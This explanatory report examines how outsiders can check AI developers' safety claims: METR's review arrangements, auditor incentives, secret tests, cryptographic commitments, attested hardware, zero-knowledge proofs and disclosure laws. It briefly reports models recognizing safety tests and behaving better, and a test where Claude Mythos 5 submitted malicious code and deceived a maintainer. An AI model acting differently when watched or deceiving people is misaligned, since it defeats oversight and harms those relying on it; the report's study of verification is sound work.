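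Letting companies withdraw silently could have distorted the results. METR wrote a private report for each participant before asking what it could publish, so a company could read its own results and then withdraw. If six companies had joined and two had left after unfavorable private reports, the public would have seen a report on four companies, with no sign that two others had taken part.

METR was unusually open about other compromises in that project. It relies on good working relationships with companies, and this affected which redactions it objected to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These admissions make METR more believable, but they also make the report's lack of criticism weaker evidence that there was nothing to criticize.

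Anthropic set out new terms for outside evaluators in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be experts, hold no equity in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the first level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, it sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. METR has the third level, which gives it access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those at the second.

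Under these terms, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. McCandlish said that the 11-week study began well before this arrangement and was separate from it, so the heavy redactions in November do not show how Anthropic will apply the new rules. METR's first report under the new terms will be better evidence of how narrow the redactions are in practice.

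SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the first level and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This is one of the parts of the report where outside scrutiny would be most useful, because one of the company's classifiers had a gap in this area for 11 months. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

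OpenAI has also loosened its terms. When METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system in summer 2026, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as embedded assessors, within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

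| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who may redact? | Who may delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies (May 2026) | METR and each company, by agreement | METR's donors | Each company, for its own non-public information | No company could block the report, but each could withdraw |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research (November 2026) | Anthropic, by inviting METR | METR's donors | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Anthropic in practice, while it decided what to redact |
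| Anthropic's new terms for METR (October 2026) | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Anthropic in practice, but it cannot veto findings |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (November 2026) | OpenAI | METR's donors, in METR's case | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |

A company that must clear a text before publication can delay it even without a formal right to do so. This hardly mattered in November, when METR published a week after it finished work at Anthropic. The summary of the OpenAI exercise appeared about ten weeks after the exercise ended. A delay of that length could matter a great deal if a report concerned a model the company was about to release.

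NDTV reports that METR uses its free access to companies' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This gives it a modest interest in staying on good terms with the companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR discloses in its assessments any conflicts it could not resolve.

METR also has to protect the information companies share with it, or they would stop sharing it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can challenge a mistaken analysis before METR publishes it.

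### How METR judges a redaction

METR (2025) asked whether the reasons Anthropic gave publicly justified, on balance, the redactions in its first sabotage risk report, and whether the public version marked those redactions accurately. It answered yes to both. In its 2026 work, METR also reports whether its conclusions depended significantly on anything the company had removed.

The third criterion is the most useful to a reader, because a redaction's length doesn't indicate its importance, but it also leaves the most to METR's discretion. In the May report on four companies, METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgment subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any such notice.

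In November, Anthropic gave a public reason for its redactions, and METR described the important ones. But the conclusions still depended heavily on the missing evidence, which careful labeling could not change. In October, METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on its access. The last request addresses a gap in all three criteria, which cover what the reviewer saw and the public did not, but not what the company never showed the reviewer.

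### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they have deeper access to private information, study the company's organization and decisions as well as its models, and check more of its statements against other evidence. Level 3 requires sustained access over a longer period, and auditors rely even less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors verify claims continuously and could rule out significant deception even by a company determined to mislead them. Rival governments might need this level of assurance to enforce an agreement on AI.

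Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a starting point for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's study of Anthropic probably falls between the two. METR had detailed data and access to staff, and it compared Anthropic's public claims with private documents. But Anthropic chose which sensitive material to withhold and supplied nearly all the data METR analyzed. If Anthropic had altered the scores of an unreleased model, METR might not have noticed.

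There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it would have had little reason to invent figures that contradicted its own public report. METR's finding is more persuasive because it was unwelcome. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game them.

The levels describe how deeply an auditor looked, not how much the public can see. A level 4 auditor could publish only one sentence, while a level 1 auditor could publish all of the audit's data. A reader would learn more from the sentence if they trust the auditor, and more from the data if they suspect the auditor is too close to the company.

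### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how this affects auditors' honesty in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, appeared in 2013.

Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors competed for this work, and one known to be strict could expect to lose customers.

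The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, continued under the usual system. For the others, the team made several changes at once: it assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

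Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had therefore passed at least 88% of the factories that broke the limit. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would pass rather than just measuring badly.

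Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, since the same people behaved differently with the same training and equipment. Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters reduced them most.

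The experiment doesn't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the team introduced most of them together. It does show that auditors can report much more honestly without their reports becoming public, since the reports still went to the regulator. The main differences were that the factory no longer controlled the auditor's income and that someone else might repeat the measurement.

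METR is in a better position than an ordinary Gujarati auditor because donors pay its staff. But companies still choose whether to invite it back, and METR has said that needing good relationships affected its decisions. Random assignment would be hard to copy while only a few organizations have the skills to assess a leading AI company. It would become more practical if a regulator or an industry fund kept a list of qualified evaluators.

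Repeating the measurements may be easier to adopt. AI companies could let a second evaluator redo a few of the first one's analyses, chosen at random, from the same confidential data. For the Anthropic study, this evaluator might recalculate the 1.9 and draw its own conclusion from the evidence on bottlenecks. If the two evaluators agreed, readers would have less reason to suspect that the conclusion depended on METR's judgment. OpenAI's four assessors could provide such a check if some of their agreed scopes overlapped.

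A second team also means more people who could leak. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which is why METR and Redwood used only OpenAI's own devices, on OpenAI's premises. Some questions also can't be settled by measurement. Independent engineers could measure how much dust a factory emitted, but a second evaluator could only estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

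### The secret cipher that experts reviewed

In 1993, the US government tried confidential review of Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Skipjack was classified, partly because anyone who knew its design could have built a version whose key the government didn't hold. Many cryptographers doubted that they should trust a secret cipher from an agency whose job included breaking ciphers.

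The government therefore invited five outside experts to examine the cipher: Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. In *SKIPJACK Review: Interim Report*, published in July 1993, they found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut and wrote that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

The panel also considered brute force, or trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so it had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as an attack on DES was in 1993. Anyone could check this calculation because it required only the key length, but they had to trust the panel's finding about shortcuts.

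The experts acknowledged that they did not have time for a full evaluation of their own. They relied partly on the NSA's account of its earlier tests and ran some additional tests themselves. On the scale used by Brundage and colleagues, their review was closer to level 1 than to level 4.

The first serious flaw that outsiders found was in the system around the cipher. Each chip sent a block of data that would let investigators recover the key for a call, and the receiving chip verified the block with a 16-bit checksum. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and finding a valid block took about 42 minutes on average on the device he tested. The user's call would then be encrypted with Skipjack, but the government could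 not unlock it.

Blaze's discovery did not contradict the panel, whose interim report covered the strength of the cipher and left the wider system for a later report. But someone who had heard only that independent experts had approved the government's secret encryption might reasonably have thought they had approved the whole product. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a device, without seeing the classified design.

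The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, which let outside cryptographers test what the panel had approved. Skipjack scrambles each block of text in 32 rounds. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack that worked if one round was left out, and published it in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. The attack needed about a quarter as much work as trying every key, which was still far beyond any computer of the time.

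This was within the panel's scope, and the panel's conclusion still held because the attack did not break the full cipher. But its report did not indicate that the margin against this kind of attack was a single round. Knowing that, an engineer choosing a cipher to protect records for decades might have picked one with a larger margin, in case attacks improved.

METR now has six employees embedded at Anthropic, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. They could correctly report that everything they examined was in order and still miss a problem in one of those places, just as the Skipjack cipher was sound but the checksum used with it was flawed.

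## Can a secret test be made checkable without publishing it?

A reviewer inside a company can read its secret tests, but everyone else has to take the reviewer's word for them. Publishing the questions would let anyone judge them but could spoil the test. Several techniques, most of them from cryptography, let outsiders check part of a secret test without seeing all of it.

### Why testers keep questions secret

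Language models learn from internet text, so a published test can end up in the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their data for copied phrases, but *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that these searches miss rephrased questions.

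In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured the effect by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, though the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Deliberate training can have a much larger effect. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions.

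Models may also recognize safety tests and behave better as a result, a problem METR raised about Claude Opus 4.6. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, drawing on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one; guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

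Because Li and colleagues asked the question directly, their result doesn't show how often models consider it unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it thought it was being tested, and found them in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that knowledge about tests acquired in training may make models act more safely, even when they never mention being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside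 evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

Secrecy prevents a model from memorizing a test, but not from detecting that a situation looks artificial. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding questions that are too easy, badly worded or marked against a wrong answer. The holder of the test can publish a few examples, but will probably choose good ones.

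### Giving the questions to an outside body

A simple remedy is for the developer to let somebody else write and keep the questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, seemed to work this way when it appeared in November 2024. Epoch said the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

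Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. The only exception was a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reports that the dispute began when an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI.

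There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to guide the model's development. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, but an outsider could not check that agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems.

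Even a held-out test of 50 problems gives only a rough check. A model that solves 25% of them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the test could detect a hugely inflated score from OpenAI but not one inflated by a few points. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it on a larger set in April 2025. That score is not evidence of cheating, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its version compute for longer, and the two sets of problems were different.

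FrontierMath also shows how long errors can remain in a secret test. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version in June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar but all their scores rose. The faulty version had therefore made the models look less capable than they were. The same kind of error would be more serious in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon than in a mathematics contest, because it would make a dangerous model look safe.

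An outside body also has to send its questions to the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions during the first test and train on them before the second. The outside body can forbid this by contract, but it would have trouble detecting a breach.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

A developer that keeps its own test can at least prove that it did not change the test after seeing the results. It does this with a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Capitalizing a single letter changes the fingerprint completely. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

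*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties that such a commitment needs. It must reveal nothing about the content (hiding), and nobody may be able to open it later to different content (binding). Suppose a developer writes the following file on March 1:

> The test consists of the 200 attached requests for help with dangerous biology. Version 4.1 of the model receives each request once, without a system prompt. Each response is graded as refused or answered, using the attached rules. The model passes if it refuses at least 190 requests.

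The developer adds a long random number to the file and, on March 1, publishes only the file's fingerprint. On March 8 it runs the test and announces that the model refused 193 requests and passed. In September, when it no longer needs the test, it publishes the whole file. Anyone can then compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one published in March.

If the developer had lowered the pass mark from 195 to 190 after seeing the result, the fingerprints would differ. To hide the change, it would have needed two files with the same fingerprint, and finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take around 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The random number stops readers from guessing the pass mark. If the file contained only a pass mark between 0 and 200, a reader could compute all 201 fingerprints and find the match.

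The fingerprint does not show that the test was good. The 200 requests might be so crude that every model would refuse them, and nobody outside could tell before September. The fingerprint also doesn't show that this was the only test. The developer could have tried five tests in February and written the file for the one the model passed, since the fingerprint proves only that the file existed by March 1. The developer could also publish 20 fingerprints and reveal the file behind only one. A numbered public register would expose the other 19, and registering the test before the model exists would rule out the private trials in February.

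The developer could also lie about the 193 refusals. Publishing a fingerprint of the model's answers would stop the developer from altering them later, but not from making them up.

Opening the file spoils the test, so the fingerprint only postpones the choice between keeping the test secret and making it checkable. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* proposes revealing a few questions that the holder cannot choose. The holder first commits to the whole list. Servers run by independent operators record when the commitment arrived, then select the questions using a public source that publishes a new random number every three seconds. Nobody can predict these numbers. The holder must reveal the selected questions, and the servers never see the others.

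Publishing a random sample of problems could have worked well for FrontierMath. Epoch has published 12 problems of its own choosing. If it had published 12 at random from the original 350, the chance that at least one was faulty would have been about 99.9%, although a mathematician would still have had to find the mistake. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare faults. If only 5% of the problems were faulty, a sample of 12 would include none of them more than half the time.

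### Running the test on attested hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of which model produced the answers, which a fingerprint can't do. These processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a secret key built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

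Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to let a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test together. The protected area first loads software that both sides can inspect, and attests that it is running that software. The developer then sends its model, and the auditor sends the questions and the grading program, all encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt them. The protected area runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that ties it to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading program.

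The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot record them during a test, and the auditor never sees the weights. A customer can later ask for an attestation that the model she is talking to has the same fingerprint as the one tested.

The prototype ran three tests of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the protected memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, about a hundredth of a graphics processor's speed.

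The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in the paper give a higher ratio. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The 21.7 figure compares an ordinary processor without protection to the graphics processor, and protection roughly doubles that. The type of processor therefore raises the cost by a larger factor than the protection does. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with protected areas, which already exist, could reduce the total to about five times the cost of an unprotected graphics processor.

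Lawfare describes a pilot of similar technology by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that others could use the approach at scale today. The basic method may be ready for that, but the largest models need many processors working together, which are harder to protect than a single processor.

Outsiders also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, which was Amazon for the prototype. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and software, and does not cover TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break into protected areas. Running the test on hardware from two manufacturers would make a false score less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in either one could then leak the model and the questions.

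### Proving the result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. For example, a verifier could confirm that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain question, without seeing the model's weights.

To make such a proof, the developer breaks the model's computation down into a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups, and commits to all the intermediate results. It then encodes these results as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, and polynomials of higher degree have a similar limit. If one number in the computation is wrong, polynomials that should match will differ at almost every point, so the verifier can check a few random points instead of repeating the whole computation.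 In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), there are about 2 × 10³⁷ points to choose from, so a cheating developer is extremely unlikely to escape detection.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. A company could prove that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy on a public test. They demonstrated it on several kinds of model, including small language models but no large ones. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported a measurement of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, in which one proof took 388 seconds.

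The technique became much faster in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

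| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use at a time | 32 billion |
| Longest text | Not comparable | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds (7 billion parameters) | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | Not comparable | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
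| Size of the proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

The proofs take too much time and storage to be used for every chatbot conversation, but they are practical for a test. If each of 4,000 dangerous requests and its answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all the answers in a little over ten hours on one graphics processor, and the proofs would take up 75 gigabytes. Proofs are far from practical for tests of AI agents, which involve much longer texts. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on a single problem.

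A more serious limitation is that FlashProve and Sable don't prove anything about the model as companies normally run it. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend slightly on the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's version of the model. Every reply had at least one token that differed from the one FlashProve's version rated most likely.

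A company could serve the whole-number version to its customers, but the model would lose some quality. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. Solberg did not test whether it refused the same harmful requests as the original. If a company tested one version and sold the other, its proof would be valid but would not cover the model its customers used.

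Song instead proposes proving the ordinary computation by checking randomly selected pieces and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every response and still pass. Song chose this threshold because common ways to save money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

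FlashProve also does not keep the test secret. It hides the weights, but the person checking a proof needs to see the question and the answer. An auditor who holds the questions could check the proofs and report the score, but the public would again have to trust the auditor. Removing the need for an auditor would require the proof to cover the grading too. *Hermes Seal* (2026) comes close to this for self-driving cars, whose predictions are much simpler to grade than an essay on virology. The verifier knows the fingerprint of a set of test images, the correct labels and the required pass marks, and the proof shows whether the car's secret predictions passed.

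Proofs may be most useful after a test, because they can show that the model in service is the one that passed. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls this technically feasible and commercially useful. However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company sees the audit questions before it commits to a model. It could therefore train a model to pass the audit, commit to it, and then prove truthfully that it was serving the certified model.

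### Why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs no secrets

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and he wrote in a remark reproduced by Willison that they had also formalized the arguments "without assumptions". Anyone can check the result, even though a company with much to gain from it produced it with an AI that few people understand.

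The formal version is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every one, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Lean also lists what a finished proof depends on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders.

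The proof of the Riemann hypothesis filled 17 million lines, far more than a person could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) certified it as correct a day after its release. A mathematician can rely on the proof without reading it if she trusts the small program that checks the steps and confirms for herself that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state.

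The proof would be just as convincing if Claude had produced a thousand wrong ones first and Anthropic had hidden them. But if a model passed a safety test only once in a thousand attempts, that pass would be almost no evidence that the model is safe. The developer's honesty matters for the test because a score reflects only a sample of the model's behavior, and the developer may have chosen the sample.

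Some tests of ability can be made public. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all stated in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that models have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The questions can be public because nobody had an answer that could leak into training data. There is also no answer key that might be wrong. The statements could still contain mistakes, but anyone can look for them.

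Nobody can do the same for the claim that a model is aligned, because nobody has written that claim as a mathematical statement. One might start with "the model gives no harmful answer to any possible input," but Lean would need an exact definition of a harmful answer. Harm is hard to define exactly because the same paragraph about a virus can be harmless in a lecture and harmful in a message to a terrorist, and an AI agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent.

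A developer could define "harmful" as whatever a certain classifier flags. That definition is precise enough for a theorem, but the theorem would be about the classifier's output rather than actual harm. A model that had learned to write harmful answers the classifier missed would still satisfy it. Even with a good definition, someone would have to find a proof that covered every input. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁴⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,024 tokens.

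Developers can prove narrower statements about the software around a model, such as that no answer reaches a user before a filter has checked it, but the proof applies only to the software it describes. Anthropic used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. However, Help Net Security reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

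## What must companies disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

Companies can choose whether to allow an outside review or publish a fingerprint of their tests, but they must comply with disclosure laws. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were the main laws in force that required developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage severe risks. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

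### California's SB 53

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

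A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company writes the framework itself and then has to follow it. The law only requires the company to describe its approach, so a company that uses no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

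A large developer that releases a new model must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, the invented sentence about a biology filter that blocked 99.2% of 4,000 dangerous requests might be enough to report that result. The company would not have to publish the requests, the model's settings or the individual answers.

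The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't have to mark or justify details it left out of a summary. The law also doesn't set up a routine review of redactions.

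Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office has to produce anonymized totals every year from 2027. California also protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not control.

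The definition of an incident is narrow and probably would not have covered the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and materially increases catastrophic risk. In the test, Mythos deceived the project's maintainer.

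SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). The attorney general would have had trouble using this ban against Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because the statement matched the company's best estimate.

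The ban does not cover most everyday safety claims, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For example, the ban would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also keep records of its tests for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act requires a public summary of the training data but not of any safety test.

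The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds voluntary commitments. Companies that follow it have a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they looked for evaluators and found none. The Code gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of an adequate search. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

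The AI Office receives each signatory's full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The public gets summaries of these documents, but only if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove details from the summaries that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It could also argue that no publication was necessary.

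The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to its source code. EU investigations of technology companies often take years, so after four months it is too soon to tell much about how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

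### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law, with a few important differences. Lawmakers replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

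Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the attorney general.

| Law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | Who may redact | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' role | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The company, with a justification | $1 million per violation |
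| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary | Full safety framework, model reports, incident reports and anything else it demands | The company, in public versions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
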